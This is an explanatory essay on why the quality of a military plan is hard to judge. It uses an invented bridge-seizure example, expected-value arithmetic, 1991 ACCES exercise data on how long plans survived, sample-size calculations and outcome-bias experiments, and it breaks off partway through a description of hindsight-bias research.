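# Why military plan quality lacks ground truth

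## What is a military plan, and what would make one good?

A military plan is a scheme, written before an operation starts, for using forces to reach an objective. It is usually written by a staff, the officers who analyse the situation and draft plans for a commander. AI tools have recently begun to do part of this work. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that the best of these tools in a 2025 US Air Force experiment reached 97 percent "viability and tactical validity" with the battle options it generated. Whether that figure is impressive depends on what would make such a plan good, which soldiers and scholars were arguing about long before a machine could write one.

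### From the mission to the order

In an invented example, a division orders one of its brigades, about four thousand soldiers with tanks and artillery, to seize a road bridge by dawn on Thursday so that the rest of the division can cross the river. An enemy company of perhaps 150 soldiers holds the far bank, and an enemy tank battalion waits in reserve two hours' drive behind it.

The brigade's staff has to state the problem before anyone proposes a way to attack. US doctrine, the official guidance on how forces should operate, calls this step mission analysis. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026), which tests language models on this step, describes what it should produce: the tasks, including those the order only implies; the limits the force must work within; the facts the staff can rely on and the assumptions it has to make to keep planning; the information the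 commander still needs; the risks; and the mission restated in one sentence.

The order gives the brigade one explicit task, to seize the bridge, and implies another, to keep it intact, because the division can't use a destroyed bridge. The brigade may not shell the village at the near end. The staff knows that the bridge can bear a tank, and assumes that the enemy's reserve will stay where it is until the shooting starts. It badly needs to know whether enemy engineers have fixed explosive charges to the piers. Mistakes at this stage carry over into later steps. If nobody has looked at the piers but the staff records that there are no charges, it will treat a guess as a fact in the rest of its planning.

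Next the staff develops courses of action, which are possible ways to carry out the mission. Suppose it develops two. In the road assault, tanks rush the bridge at first light behind heavy artillery fire. In the upstream crossing, infantry paddle boats across the river at night, six kilometres from the bridge, and attack the defenders from behind. The upstream crossing should result in fewer deaths, but it will probably capture the bridge some hours late.

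The staff then screens its candidate courses. Miller (2020), in *Evaluating Strategies*, gives three questions that the US Defense Department uses to do this. They ask whether a course is suitable, meaning it would achieve the objective if it worked; feasible with the forces and supplies at hand; and acceptable, with benefits that outweigh its costs and a sound legal basis. Officers play the remaining courses through on a map, move and countermove, with one of them acting for the enemy. They then compare the courses, often in a table that scores each one on weighted criteria such as speed, simplicity and likely losses. The commander picks a course, amends one, or tells the staff to think again. Once the commander has settled on a course, the staff writes the order, which sets out what each unit must do, when, and with whose support.

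The US Army calls the whole sequence the military decision-making process and describes it in FM 5-0, which it relaunched in 2022 as a dedicated planning manual (Stenson, 2022, *New and updated field manuals aid commanders, staffs*). Joint doctrine, which covers operations by several services together, follows nearly the same order. The Air Force tools were used partway through the sequence. They generated courses of action, and people chose among them. In one example from Henley's article, a bomber could approach its target from several directions, each with its own risks and needs for refuelling, reconnaissance and suppression of air defences.

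Planning time is often very short, and units then skip some of the steps, according to *Military Decisionmaking Process*, an Army handbook of lessons learned that draws on deployed units and on trainers at the Army's Combat Training Centers. The handbook also ties a unit's success directly to its staff's skill at the process. That may well be right, but a trainer who watches a well-drilled brigade win cannot easily separate the effect of the planning from that of the drill.

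### Plan quality as an expectation

On Wednesday night the brigade's staff cannot know what the enemy will do, or how deep the river will be. Plan quality therefore has to mean how well a plan could be expected to serve the commander's aims, given what the staff could know when it wrote the plan. Decision theory has a standard way to write down such an expectation:

Q(p) = Σₛ P(s | k) × U(r(p, s))

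Q(p) is the quality of plan p. Each s is one possible situation, described by everything the staff does not control, including the enemy's position and intentions, the weather, and luck. k is what the staff knew or could have found out in the time it had, and P(s | k) is the probability of s given k. The result of using plan p in situation s is r(p, s), and U is a number for how much the commander would value that result. Σ adds up the products over all situations, so a plan's quality is the average value of its results, weighted by how likely each situation was.

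Reduce the brigade's unknowns to one, whether the bridge carries charges, and let U run from 0 for a disaster to 100 for an intact bridge at dawn without a casualty. The staff might then arrive at values like these:

| Course of action | No charges | Charges |
|---|---|---|
| Road assault | 80 | 10 |
| Upstream crossing | 60 | 50 |

If the bridge is rigged with explosives, the defenders will see the tanks coming and blow it up, which is why the figure is 10. Soldiers who arrive from behind have a fair chance of reaching the firing point before the defenders can set off the charges.

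One officer puts the probability of charges at 20 percent and so gets a quality of 0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 10 = 66 for the road assault and 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 50 = 58 for the upstream crossing. A colleague puts the probability at 50 percent and gets 45 for the assault and 55 for the crossing. The crossing scores higher when the probability of charges is above one in three.

Both officers have read the same reports, and neither has made an error. One thinks the enemy wants to keep the bridge for a counterattack, while the other remembers that the same enemy blew up the last two bridges on the river. There are no frequency data for this bridge on this Thursday to check their estimates against. Even finding charges on the bridge would not show that the first officer's estimate was wrong, since an event with a probability of one in five sometimes happens.

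Officers can also disagree about the values of U. A third officer accepts the 20 percent but cares more about casualties, and lowers the value of a successful road assault from 80 to 65. The road plan's quality then falls to 54, below the crossing's 58. In principle the commander could settle this, because plan quality refers to the commander's aims. But commanders hardly ever state in their guidance how many casualties they would accept to save an hour, and the division commander, who has to get three more brigades over the river, might accept a different number. The weights in the staff's comparison table are a rough, improvised version of U, and they are often chosen by the people the table is supposed to advise.

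Success is harder to judge at the level of national strategy, which Miller writes about. Policymakers do not always supply clear objectives, so the strategist may have to offer a personal reading of them. Miller also observes that two analysts can disagree about whether the same outcome was a success. He proposes measuring success by how far a strategy moves an actor toward its objectives, with or without a victory. That makes U a scale instead of a yes or no, which is an improvement, though people can still place the same result at different points on it.

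No staff computes Q. Nobody can list all the situations, and any that nobody thinks of is in effect given a probability of zero. The enemy also reacts. If he spots the boats he will move, so a situation has to include how he would respond to each thing he might see. And because k includes what the staff could have found out, people can also disagree about whether a competent staff would have sent a drone to look at the piers. The formula is useful as a definition because it specifies what two people disagree about when one calls a plan good and the other does not.

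### Document, decision, execution, result

Suppose the brigade chooses the road assault and Thursday goes well. Someone who then calls it a good plan could mean any of four things. The document may have been good, in that it was clear, complete and free of contradictions, so every company knew where to be and when. The decision to adopt it may have been good, because no other course of action available on Wednesday night had a better expected result. The execution may have been good, with the tank crews keeping to their timings and the gunners hitting their targets. Probably most often, the speaker just means that the result was good, because the division has its bridge.

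Any of these can occur without the others. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues point out that a plan can be fluent and coherent while omitting a critical judgement or breaking a governing constraint, so the quality of the writing is little evidence of the quality of the decision. A decision can be right even though the plan has a low Q, if every alternative was worse. Miller describes a weak state whose good strategy cannot succeed against a more powerful rival, and notes that a bad strategy can succeed through luck or because the adversary adopted a worse one.

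Q is a property of the scheme that the document describes, and it is used to guide the decision. Execution affects Q only to the extent that someone could foresee it. For example, the upstream crossing deserves a lower Q if everyone knows that the brigade's infantry have never handled boats at night. But a well-trained platoon getting lost doesn't lower Q, even if the operation fails as a result.

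### What ground truth would be

In some fields, an evaluator can avoid arguments like the one over the bridge because there is ground truth, a correct answer established independently of the evaluator that anyone can check a judgement against. For example, an evaluator can test a function that is supposed to sort names alphabetically by running it on a thousand lists. If the names come back in the wrong order, the function is wrong, regardless of the programmer's reputation or the evaluator's taste. A computer can also check a mathematical proof if its author writes every step in a formal language. A program then confirms that each step follows from the axioms and earlier steps.

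Tests can miss a bug, and a formal statement can fail to capture what the mathematician meant. Within those limits, two evaluators who disagree can rerun the check to find out which of them is wrong, but the officers who disagree about the bridge have no such check.

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues draw the same contrast. They write that most tests of AI agents check whether the agent completed a task with an externally verifiable outcome, such as fixing a software fault, and that operational planning has no such outcome. It also has no single model answer, since two mission analysis briefs can differ in wording, organisation and emphasis and both be sound. The paper uses the phrase "expert ground truth" for the list of requirements that its planners wrote for grading each brief, but the list is not ground truth in the strict sense. Each requirement has to cite doctrine or a document in the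 scenario, so the list is far from arbitrary, but it still records what some experts think a brief should contain, and other experts might have written a different one. It is a proxy standard, meaning something measurable that evaluators use in place of plan quality.

Some statements in a plan have ground truth. An engineer can establish whether a bridge will bear a seventy-tonne tank, and a staff that gets this wrong has made a factual error. But there is no ground truth for the overall judgment that one plan is better than another.

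### Without agreed criteria, can anyone judge a plan?

A sceptic can go further and argue that if judges share no criteria, calling a plan good only expresses approval. The political scientist Richard Betts considers this doubt as it applies to whole wars in *Is Strategy an Illusion?* (2000). He defines strategy as "a plan for using military means to achieve political ends" and examines ten critiques of the idea that it can work. One sceptical argument is that nobody can evaluate strategies because there are no agreed criteria for telling good ones from bad. On that view, people who call a past strategy brilliant are mostly judging it by how the war ended.

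Walling (2015), in *Is Strategy an Illusion?*, a review of the book in which Betts updated the article, lists many of the other critiques, and they fit neatly onto the terms of the formula. Some challenge P, because the political result of using force is hard to predict, war has more variables than a mind can hold, and the enemy's actions also affect the outcome. Others challenge U, because many groups influence policy in a democracy, which makes it hard to set a coherent aim, and the compromises between them may serve nobody's aim very well. A third group challenges the link between the plan and what forces then do. This group includes friction, the accidents and delays that make simple things difficult in war, and what Betts calls goal displacement, in which an organisation comes to treat its standard procedures as ends in themselves.

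Betts answers the critiques one at a time. In Walling's account, he shows that each is partial at best, because they prove that strategy is difficult but not that it is impossible, which the sceptic would have to show. The same reply applies to the complaint about criteria, since judges who lack a perfect standard may still be able to compare strategists by their relative foresight. Betts still rates the prospects for successfully implementing any particular strategy as weak at best, but he sets out the conditions under which one can work.

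Betts also continues to judge strategies himself. According to Walling, he prefers plans with few parts because they are less exposed to friction. He criticizes half-measures, citing the Prussian theorist Clausewitz's remark that nobody who wants to cross a wide ditch begins by jumping halfway. These criteria are sensible but not agreed on. Walling objects that moderate threats may call for a limited response, such as drone strikes or special operations, even at the risk that these turn out to be half-measures. The two men, both well informed, disagree about how much force a given aim is worth, and therefore about U and probably about P as well.

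Miller makes the most direct attempt to find common ground, partly because he finds that US doctrine offers little beyond the assessment of risk. He proposes that a good strategy balances ends, ways and means, takes account of its environment, is candid about risk, makes few assumptions, and is both elegant (clear and executable) and creative. He builds the list largely from four writers on business strategy, and their overlap is some evidence against the sceptic's view. All four ask whether a strategy fits its environment and, in some form, whether it fits the organisation's resources or strengths.

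The agreement is general, though, and it weakens when people judge a particular case. All three officers at the bridge would agree that a plan should be candid about risk, but they would still disagree about the charges. Miller claims that a strategy that meets more of the criteria is more likely to succeed, though he grants that meeting all six guarantees nothing. He bases this on the literature and on more than five years of teaching strategy. The claim is reasonable, but he does not test it by scoring a set of strategies in advance and then counting which ones worked.

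A better reason to think the sceptic overreaches is that people who disagree about P and U can still agree that one plan is worse than another. Suppose the brigade had a third course of action, which was to launch the same road assault an hour after the artillery stopped firing, when the defenders had been warned and had had time to recover. Whether or not the bridge carries charges, this plan does worse than the original assault and loses more lives. All the officers must therefore rank it below the original, whatever probability they give to charges and however they weigh lives against hours. Where they do differ, they can use the arithmetic to decide what to investigate. The first two officers disagree about whether the probability of charges is above or below one in three, and a patrol to the piers might settle that. It would do less to bring the officer who cares more about casualties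 into agreement, because that disagreement is partly about values.

People can rank some plans against each other, even though nobody has a complete ranking. The remaining cases are close calls between courses of action that each have competent defenders, and these are mostly the ones commanders have to decide. They are hard to settle by adopting a plan and seeing whether it works in battle, because forces change a plan once operations start, chance and the enemy help determine the result, and nobody sees what the rejected plan would have done.

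## How much of a plan is carried out as written?

Soldiers often say that no plan survives contact with the enemy. The saying shortens a more careful statement by Helmuth von Moltke, who led the Prussian General Staff for three decades. In an 1871 essay on strategy, he wrote that no plan of operations extends with any certainty beyond the first meeting with the enemy's main force. The first battle creates a situation nobody could have foreseen, and the commander has to decide afresh. Moltke still thought planning was worthwhile. His staff had worked out in detail how the railways would assemble the armies that invaded France in 1870, and he held that a mistake in this first deployment could hardly be corrected later in the campaign.

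Dwight Eisenhower made a different point when he said that "plans are worthless, but planning is everything." He was speaking as president, on 14 November 1957, to a reserve of business executives who would help run the government in a national emergency, and he said he had heard the remark long ago in the Army. He explained that an emergency is by definition unexpected, so it will not happen the way anyone planned for it. The first thing to do, he said, is to throw out the plans and start again, but people who have not been planning cannot do that intelligently.

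Moltke's claim is easier to test than Eisenhower's, because how far ahead a plan holds can be measured, while what planners retain once the plan no longer applies is much harder to observe.

### Counting what survives

In the late 1980s and early 1990s, the US Army Research Institute tried to measure how well plans hold up, using the Army Command and Control Evaluation System (ACCES). ACCES is based on the idea that a headquarters staff watches the battlefield, compares it with what the commander wants, and issues new orders when the two differ. On this view, a good plan needs few unforeseen corrections. *The Army Command and Control Evaluation System (ACCES)* (Halpin, 1996) describes how observers sat in command posts during exercises and wrote down what the staff knew, decided and ordered. Analysts then compared these notes with the record of the simulated battle.

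ACCES divides a plan into four elements: the mission, the schedule, the boundaries between units, and the task organisation, meaning which units serve under which commander. The researchers measured the extent to which these elements stayed in effect unchanged for the plan's intended period. Changes that the plan itself provided for did not count against it. *Overview of Army Tactical Planning Performance Research* (Fallesen, 1993) reports that six divisions averaged 72 percent, with scores from 40 to 98. The researchers first called this measure "plan quality" and later renamed it "planning effectiveness".

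Reports on two five-day exercises in 1991 give more detail. Each exercise put a division's headquarters into the field, while a computer simulated the fighting against a capable opposing force. *ACCES Assessment of Command and Control During a Division-Level CPX, Late Spring* (Castro, Collingwood and colleagues, 1992) covers the first exercise, and *ACCES Assessment of Command and Control During a Division-Level CPX, Summer 1991* (Castro, Hicks and colleagues, 1992) covers the second.

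| Measure | Late spring 1991 | Summer 1991 |
|---|---|---|
| Plan elements left unchanged | 30 of 52 (58%) | 22 of 36 (61%) |
| Hours in effect, out of hours intended | 112.9 of 288 (39%) | 14.6 of 140 (10%) |
| Plans that lasted their intended time | 2 of 11 | 0 of 5 |
| Plans completed without major change | 0 of 13 | 0 of 9 |
| Median time in effect | 12 hours | 4.2 hours |

Fallesen gives the summer division's score as 19 of 32 elements, or 59 percent, which leaves out one plan issued by the rear command post. Observers could establish an intended lifetime for five of the summer plans, and none lasted that long. Together the five were meant to run for 140 hours but ran for 14.6, about 10 percent of the intended time, or about three hours each instead of 28. The summary of the summer report misreports this as 10 percent of the plans lasting their intended time, and Fallesen repeats the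 error.

Each plan has four elements, and a major change to any one of them means the plan did not survive, so three fifths of the elements could survive even though no plan did. If each of the nine summer plans had lost a single element, 27 of the 36 elements, or 75 percent, would have survived, and still no plan would have run unchanged. If every element instead had a 61 percent chance of surviving, independently of the others, all four would survive in only about 14 percent of plans (0.61⁴ ≈ 0.14). At the six-division average of 72 percent, the figure would be 27 percent. Real changes are not independent, because a new mission usually brings a new schedule, so these figures only illustrate how much less often whole plans survive than single elements.

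The element count also does not reflect when a change happens. The two divisions kept almost the same share of elements, but the spring division's plans ran for 39 percent of their intended hours and the summer division's for 10 percent.

These figures are rough. Observers recorded only a sample of what each staff did, and many were new to the method. The spring report lists two plans that lasted their full time but none that were completed without major change, so the observers probably had some latitude in deciding what counted as a change. The summer figures omit a plan that was still in force after 27.3 hours when the exercise ended, which makes the plans look somewhat shorter-lived than they were.

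Most of the plans ACCES counted were revisions issued during the battle. The summer division started with a four-phase plan written before the exercise and did not abandon it until the fourth day. How long a plan lasted therefore depends on the level of detail. The broad scheme held for about three days, while the orders that filled it in typically held for a few hours.

Even so, the numbers fit Moltke's claim well. In the spring exercise, plans from the first day ran for 80 percent of their intended time. Plans from the third day, after the division had met the enemy, ran for less than 10 percent. Across 106 plans from nine exercises, Halpin finds that the median plan lasted 4.9 hours. First-day plans lasted about 13 hours, and second-day plans about four.

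### Why the orders changed

The most common cause was an enemy stronger than the staff expected. Both 1991 divisions underestimated the opposing force when they planned attacks, then had to move units from one commander to another to gather enough strength. In a third exercise that Halpin describes, a division reorganised its units 12 times because the enemy reacted more strongly than expected.

Traffic jams on the main supply routes also upset schedules in both exercises, and in the summer exercise they ended a plan within an hour. Obstacles and destroyed bridges delayed that division's reserve. Boundaries between units changed least, once in the spring and twice in the summer.

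Some orders failed because they came too late. Observers could compare intended and actual timings for ten of the summer division's orders, and units carried out only three of these on time. The staff was also working from late information. Nine of the 15 situation reports it received were overdue, as were eight of the nine intelligence summaries. A late order can fail without anyone deciding to change it, because the time to carry it out has passed.

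At least one upheaval was caused by the director of the summer exercise rather than by the enemy or the staff. The director judged that the division had practised attacking enough, and steered the scenario to put it on the defensive. Castro and colleagues suspect that this made the division's plans look worse, although they could not find specific examples in their data.

### Branches and sequels

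Branches and sequels are the standard way planners prepare for change. A branch is an alternative built into a plan in case events don't go as expected. A sequel is a plan for the next operation, depending on how the current one ends. The brigade that has to seize the road bridge might write a branch in which its infantry cross upstream if a patrol finds explosives on the piers. It might also write one sequel in which its tanks move forward to block the enemy's reserve once the bridge is safe, and another in which engineers build a floating bridge if the defenders have blown up the old one.

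ACCES does not count switching to a branch as changing the plan, so writing branches ought to raise a staff's score. But few staffs wrote them. Fallesen reports that 75 percent of the divisions and corps in one series of exercises developed no sequels. The summer division put no contingencies into the plans it wrote during the exercise. The spring division's original plan contained some, but the division never used them because the battle did not develop in any of the ways they covered.

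Three yes-or-no unknowns give eight combinations, but the summer division never considered more than two courses of action for a plan. Fallesen cites a hypothesis by Serfaty and colleagues that staffs skip contingency planning when they expect no surprises, because they see no need for it, and also when they are very uncertain, because there are too many possibilities to prepare for, so they wait and see.

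### Is a stable plan a good plan?

Suppose the company guarding the bridge slips away at midnight, and the brigade's scouts notice. A quick staff cancels the dawn assault, sends the nearest battalion across at once and gives it a new objective on the far side. Because the staff changed the schedule and the mission, its plan keeps two of four elements and scores 50 percent. A staff that ignores the scouts and attacks an empty position at dawn scores 100 percent. Halpin's illustration of a typical exercise includes an order that adjusts schedules "due to unexpected early success", which would lower the division's score if counted mechanically.

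Stability also depends on the kind of operation. In the 1991 exercises, plans lasted longer when the divisions defended than when they attacked, so a division can raise its stability by defending. It can also do so by planning for a shorter period or writing vaguer orders. A plan that lasts six hours has a stability of 50 percent if the staff meant it for 12 hours, but 12.5 percent if they meant it for 48. A vague order rarely needs changing. If the brigade's order had only told its battalions to take the bridge when conditions allowed, almost nothing that happened on Thursday could have contradicted it.

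The measure is still worth using, because a plan's early collapse can show that its assumptions were poor. The summer exercise is a fairly good example. Observers could check 25 of the division's assessments of the enemy, and 21 were right or at least not wrong, but Castro and colleagues conclude that the staff failed to use them effectively when it planned. They could also compare 18 of the staff's analyses of courses of action with later events. Seven were incorrect, and in most of those the staff had misjudged the chance of accomplishing the mission. Castro and colleagues describe the staff's predictions as overly optimistic.

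In terms of the formula for plan quality, the staff put too little probability on situations it should have anticipated from its own information. That is a fault in the plan, whatever happened afterwards. A single plan may fail early through bad luck, but bad luck is a much less likely explanation when plan after plan fails and the staff has mostly expected too much success. Stability is therefore better evidence about a staff over many plans than about any single plan, and it is most useful when someone has recorded the reason for each change. A change should count against the plan if it was forced by an enemy tank battalion that the intelligence section had already reported, but not if it was made to exploit a gap.

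ACCES included measures for sorting changes by cause, such as the share of changes that did not result from poor analysis or bad reporting. But for the summer exercise, Castro and colleagues mostly offer judgements instead of figures. They firmly rule out only poor coordination as a cause of the division's failed plans, since the staff completed 282 of the 286 coordination attempts whose outcome observers could score.

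### Who gets the credit?

Revision also makes it hard to grade a plan by its result. In Halpin's illustration, a division has to protect a corps's northern flank for seven days. Its commander chooses an aggressive plan to drive north, meet the enemy on the move, and counterattack instead of preparing defences. Over the next three days the headquarters changes the schedule, resources, boundaries, mission and task organisation. By the third day the corps can no longer support the aggressive approach and gives the division more room to fall back. On the fifth day the division has used about 70 percent of its resources, including extra ones from the corps, but it is still holding its sector and will probably accomplish its mission.

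By the fifth day the division was no longer carrying out the plan its commander had chosen. Its success came from the original plan, at least five revisions, the corps's help and the skill of the troops, so it does not show whether the original plan was good. Good officers may have rescued a poor plan, or the plan may have been sound and the early attacks may have gained the time that made the later defence possible.

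Halpin concludes that neither ACCES nor any other known method can evaluate the commander's basic concept in such a case. This is partly why the researchers measured the staff's work and not the outcome of the battle, which depends heavily on what subordinate units do. Other researchers have compared ratings of staffs with battle results, but a correlation between the two would not show how good a particular plan was. An evaluator can at least keep every version of a plan, with the time and reason for each change, and judge each decision by what the staff knew at the time. This narrows the problem but does not show how much credit or blame the first version deserves for the final result.

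### What the planners keep

If plans change this much, perhaps Eisenhower was right that the main benefit of planning is the understanding a staff gains from it. Some evidence in Fallesen's review supports this. In interviews with 48 battalion commanders, most of those with experience of the 1991 Gulf War said the formal planning process had worked well during the months of preparation. Once the fighting began, they stopped using it and stopped writing full operations orders. Instead they worked from the commander's intent (a short statement of what the operation should achieve) and brief orders that changed one thing at a time. Officers can work this way only if they already know the situation well.

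Fallesen and colleagues also ran an experiment in which pairs of officers chose between two courses of action. Some pairs worked however they liked, and others followed structured steps. The pairs who followed the steps understood the situation better and were more likely to choose the better course of action. No battle followed, so the experiment did not test whether structured planning helps a staff recover when a plan fails.

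In the same experiment, however, the officers missed 78 percent of the facts that experts considered necessary for the problem, and averaged only 34 percent on a test of how well they knew the situation. Understanding also does not spread through a staff automatically. In a battalion exercise that Kaplan studied in 1980, staff members could later recall only 63 percent of the information they had received from one another. Planning under pressure may add little to anyone's understanding. In the third exercise that Halpin describes, planners reacting to a run of failed plans were in such a hurry to publish the next one that they began to use only the information that was easiest to get.

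None of these studies tests Eisenhower's claim directly. Researchers could do so by having two staffs carry out the same plan, one that wrote it and one that had just received it, then making the plan fail and comparing how quickly each staff recovered. The result would matter for plans drafted by software, because the staffs using them did not write them.

Plans would still have value even if the staff that wrote the plan recovered faster. Most of the brigade's four thousand soldiers are absent when the staff plans, and they learn the scheme from the order. The plan also determines where troops and equipment are when the surprise comes. If nobody planned for the upstream crossing, the boats will still be in a depot on Thursday morning, however well the staff understands the river. Moltke made much the same point about the first deployment of an army.

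## What can the result of a battle say about the plan?

Suppose the brigade at the river takes its bridge and, unusually, carries out its plan exactly as written. Since no later revisions contributed to the success, a reviewer might hope to judge the plan by its result, as people often do. Miller finds that a US joint doctrine note alludes to success as the main measure of a good strategy. He agrees that the outcome should be one part of an evaluation, though it is available only afterwards. How much weight it deserves depends first on how much chance affects the result.

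### One success

Call a plan good if it would succeed in 60 percent of the situations the staff might face, and ordinary if it would succeed in 50 percent. A reviewer who has not read the plan considers the two equally likely, and then hears that the brigade has the bridge. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives:

P(good | success) = (0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.30 / 0.55 ≈ 0.55

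If 100 brigades have good plans and 100 have ordinary ones, 60 of the first group and 50 of the second will succeed. Of the 110 successful brigades, 60 had a good plan, so a victory raises the reviewer's probability that the plan was good from 50 percent to about 55 percent. A defeat lowers it to about 44 percent.

Each further result changes the probability only slightly. A success multiplies the odds that the plan is good by 0.6/0.5, or 1.2, and a failure multiplies them by 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. If the brigade could somehow use its plan ten times and succeeded six times, as a good plan would on average, the odds would be 1.2⁶ × 0.8⁴ ≈ 1.22 to 1. That is a probability of about 55 percent, the same as after a single success. It would take 17 successes without a failure to raise the probability above 95 percent.

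A reviewer can learn much more from a result when the plans differ greatly in their chances of success. If a good plan worked nine times in ten and a bad one once in ten, a single success would raise the probability that the plan was good from 50 to 90 percent. But a staff that screens its courses of action for feasibility will already have rejected most of the hopeless ones. The plans that reach the commander are likely to have more similar chances of success, so the result of a single battle is weak evidence of whether the chosen plan was good.

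### How many battles would be enough?

A statistician would ask how many times each plan has to be tried before the difference between 60 and 50 percent shows up reliably. By the usual convention, the test may wrongly report a difference between two equally good plans 5 percent of the time, and it must detect a real difference of this size 80 percent of the time (its "power"). The number of trials needed for each plan is then:

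n = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.55 × 0.45) + 0.842 × √(0.6 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.5)]² / (0.6 − 0.5)²

n = (1.379 + 0.589)² / 0.01 ≈ 387.3

The numbers 1.96 and 0.842 come from the normal curve and correspond to the 5 percent and the 80 percent. The 0.55 is the average of the two success rates, and the square roots measure how widely chance scatters the results. Rounding up gives 388 trials of each plan, or 776 battles. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, smaller differences take far more trials to detect. Distinguishing a 50 percent success rate from 55 percent takes more than 1,500 trials of each plan, compared with 39 for 80 percent.

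No war supplies even the 39. An army normally uses a plan once, and its next operation involves another river, other troops and an enemy who has learned something. Nobody assigns plans to battles at random. Commanders who are short of time or troops tend to gamble because they lack safer options, so gambles will fail more often partly because of those circumstances. Battles in the same war are not independent trials, since they share an army, an enemy and often a season. Five engagements that a division loses because its radios don't work are closer to one piece of evidence than to five.

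In *Strategy Is Only Partly an Illusion*, a study of how to judge foreign policy decisions, Friedman and Zeckhauser contrast those decisions with poker. It is hard to tell from a few hands who plays well, because good players lose many hands, but a player's winnings reflect skill more reliably as the number of hands grows. In foreign policy, they write, it is difficult to distinguish skill from luck in one or a few cases.

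A commander with a long career is more like the poker player. But Friedman and Zeckhauser note that some scholars attribute Napoleon's victories largely to luck, although most experts think he was an unusually effective strategist. His record is also evidence about Napoleon and his army together, and it cannot show how good the plan for any one of his battles was.

### Why success rates mislead

Even if an evaluator had thousands of trials, the share of successes could still point to the wrong plan, as Friedman and Zeckhauser show with two lotteries. Lottery A has a 60 percent chance of paying $10, and Lottery B has a 20 percent chance of paying $100. Otherwise they pay nothing. A wins more often, but its tickets are worth an average of 0.6 × $10 = $6, compared with 0.2 × $100 = $20 for B, so anyone who isn't highly averse to risk should choose B.

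Over a thousand plays, A will win about 600 times and pay about $6,000, while B will win about 200 times and pay about $20,000. An evaluator who counts wins will rate A three times as high as B, and more plays will make that evaluator more confident. Counting wins can even favour bets that lose money. For example, a bet that wins $1 nine times in ten and otherwise loses $20 costs the player an average of $1.10 a round.

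A commander who attacks only weakly held villages will succeed nearly every time but may achieve very little. Another might attack a town with a one-in-five chance of taking it, because capturing it would end the campaign and a failed attempt would mean a few dozen casualties. Attacking the town could well be the better decision, even though it will fail four times out of five and then look like a blunder.

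Poker players avoid the problem by counting money instead of hands won. War and foreign policy have no comparable unit. Friedman and Zeckhauser discuss President Jimmy Carter's failed attempt to rescue the American hostages in Iran. Eight US servicemembers died in the attempt, and 52 embassy employees remained captive. The material stakes were small for a major military decision, but the country's morale and reputation for resolve were also at stake. We have no accepted way to measure these, or to weigh the failure against Carter's success in mediating the Camp David Accords of 1978.

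Other famous decisions are also hard to judge from their results. The 2011 raid that killed Osama bin Laden is one of President Barack Obama's most celebrated successes, but Friedman and Zeckhauser point out that success does not prove the risk was reasonable. Obama was unsure at the time whether the intelligence was strong enough.

They make the opposite point about President Lyndon Johnson's decision to send combat troops to Vietnam. Johnson and his advisers generally knew that it was a long shot, but thought it worth trying because they feared that communism would spread across the region. To prove that they misjudged the trade-off, a critic would need at least four quantities, as a rational leader would have estimated them at the time:

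- the probability that escalation would preserve a non-communist South Vietnam
- the expected cost of the war
- the probability that the fall of Saigon would set off uprisings elsewhere
- the cost to the United States if it did

Nobody can estimate any of them precisely, even knowing that the United States lost the war. Proof would require precise estimates, but a historian who only wants to know which side of the argument is more plausible can use rougher ones. Even those have to come from what people knew in 1965, and the defeat is at best indirect evidence about that.

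### Judges who know how it ended

One success is weak evidence that a plan was good if the reviewer knows nothing else about the plan, but a reviewer who knows everything the planners knew should ignore the result. Experiments suggest that people find it very hard to ignore a result they know.

*Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) reports five experiments. In the first, 20 undergraduates rated 15 medical decisions on a scale from 3 (clearly correct, with the opposite choice inexcusable) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). In one case, a 55-year-old man had a heart condition. A bypass operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8 percent of patients die from it. His physician decided to operate. The students read this case twice, far apart in the list, once with a successful operation and once with a fatal one. The instructions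 reminded them to rate the thinking behind the decision.

The students gave the physician an average rating of 0.85 when the patient lived and −0.05 when he died. Across all the matched pairs of cases, they rated the successful version an average of 0.70 points higher. They rated the successful version higher in 44 percent of pairs, the failed version higher in 9 percent, and both the same in the rest. Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether the outcome should have counted. Seven said it should not, and one was unsure. Four of the eight believed they had ignored it, but all four had given higher ratings to successes.

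The third experiment uses gambles decided by a fair roulette wheel, which mostly answers the objection that the students suspected the physician of knowing something they didn't. In one case a man turns down a certain $200 for an 80 percent chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, participants rated his decision at 7.5 on average if he won and −6.5 if he lost. When someone took the safe option instead, participants thought less of the choice if the gamble would have paid off.

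In the fifth experiment, the outcome misled people about who was the better decision maker. Each of 111 students in a class on decision making imagined sharing the winnings of a fellow student who chose twice between two decks of cards, with a red card paying $20. One deck was half red and half black, and the other was a mystery deck with an unknown mix. In one version, the fellow student drew red from the mystery deck and then switched to the ordinary one, which was a slight mistake because the red card was a reason to think the mystery deck had more reds. In another version, the student drew black and then switched, which was correct. Participants could then change how willing they were to let this person choose for them again. After the wins, 13 became more willing and one became less willing. After the losses, three became more willing and 12 became less willing.

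The effect has held up in a larger test. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the bypass case with 692 people recruited online, using preregistered hypotheses. Each person read only one version, so nobody could repeat an earlier rating from memory. The average rating was 1.78 when the operation succeeded and 0.68 when it failed. Unlike the students in 1988, most of these participants thought the outcome ought to count. But the 44 who thought it should not were also affected, with averages of 1.71 for success and 0.96 for failure. Because the replication used a single medical case, it is better evidence that the effect is robust than that it applies widely.

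Outcome bias also affects professionals. In *Either a medal or a corporal*, Lipshitz gave officers of the Israel Defense Forces four versions of one military decision. The decision maker either obeyed orders or disobeyed them to do something more appropriate, and each choice either succeeded or failed. The officers considered the successful decisions more justified, although the cases were otherwise identical. *Even seasoned pilots fall prey to outcome bias* (Dolan, 2024) reports a similar result for experienced pilots who judged decisions in simulated flight scenarios.

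In these experiments the reader usually knows the odds. After a real battle there are no agreed odds, and a second bias can distort the reviewer's estimate of them. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003, a reprint of a 1975 paper) describes the founding experiments on this bias. Students in Israel read a passage of about 150 words about an unfamiliar event. One passage described the war that began in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal. The Gurkhas had only about 12,000 men but fought bravely in mountains that suited them, while the British had numerous setbacks.

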